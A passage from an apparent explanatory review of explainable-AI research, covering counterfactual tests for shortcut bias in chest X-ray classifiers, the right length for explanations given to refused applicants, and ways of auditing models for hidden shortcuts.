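Checking for a bias is easier when people already suspect it. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes classifiers that detect fluid around the lungs, trained on datasets in which the X-ray view predicted the diagnosis with increasing strength. Changing only the view altered 11 percent of predictions for the unbiased classifier and 47 percent for the most biased one. A standard accuracy measure on ordinary X-rays stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 and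 didn't reveal the problem. The test worked because the experimenters already suspected the view and told the program to change it.

### Choosing the length for the task

Sun and colleagues argue that people affected by a decision care little about variables that didn't contribute to it. This is a good reason to give a refused applicant a short explanation, especially as people are most willing to act on small changes. The explanation should also suggest changes the applicant can realistically make, which matters more than reducing two changes to one. The shortest explanation may not help an applicant who wants to challenge the decision, because it could omit the factor that makes the decision unfair.

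Short explanations could also make people too confident, but these studies don't show that shortness is the cause. Tominaga and colleagues varied the number of changes, and people accepted long explanations as readily as short ones, even though every explanation omitted the real reason. People trusted wrong outputs in the insulin and dog-breed studies, but the experimenters didn't vary explanation length. A direct test would give people one, three or ten true reasons for the same decisions and count how often they accept a wrong decision.

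A simple explanation works well for predicting a model's decisions if the model relies on something large and easy to recognise, such as snow. If the model relies on a subtle difference between similar animals, highlighting fewer pixels is unlikely to help. Someone checking a single label may learn more from similar training images if they know enough about the subject to compare them.

One short explanation may leave out a shortcut the model uses, so an auditor looking for unknown faults is safer comparing explanations across many inputs, as Boreiko and colleagues did when they found the watermarks on apple photographs. Once the auditor suspects a feature, the best test is a sparse edit that changes only that feature.
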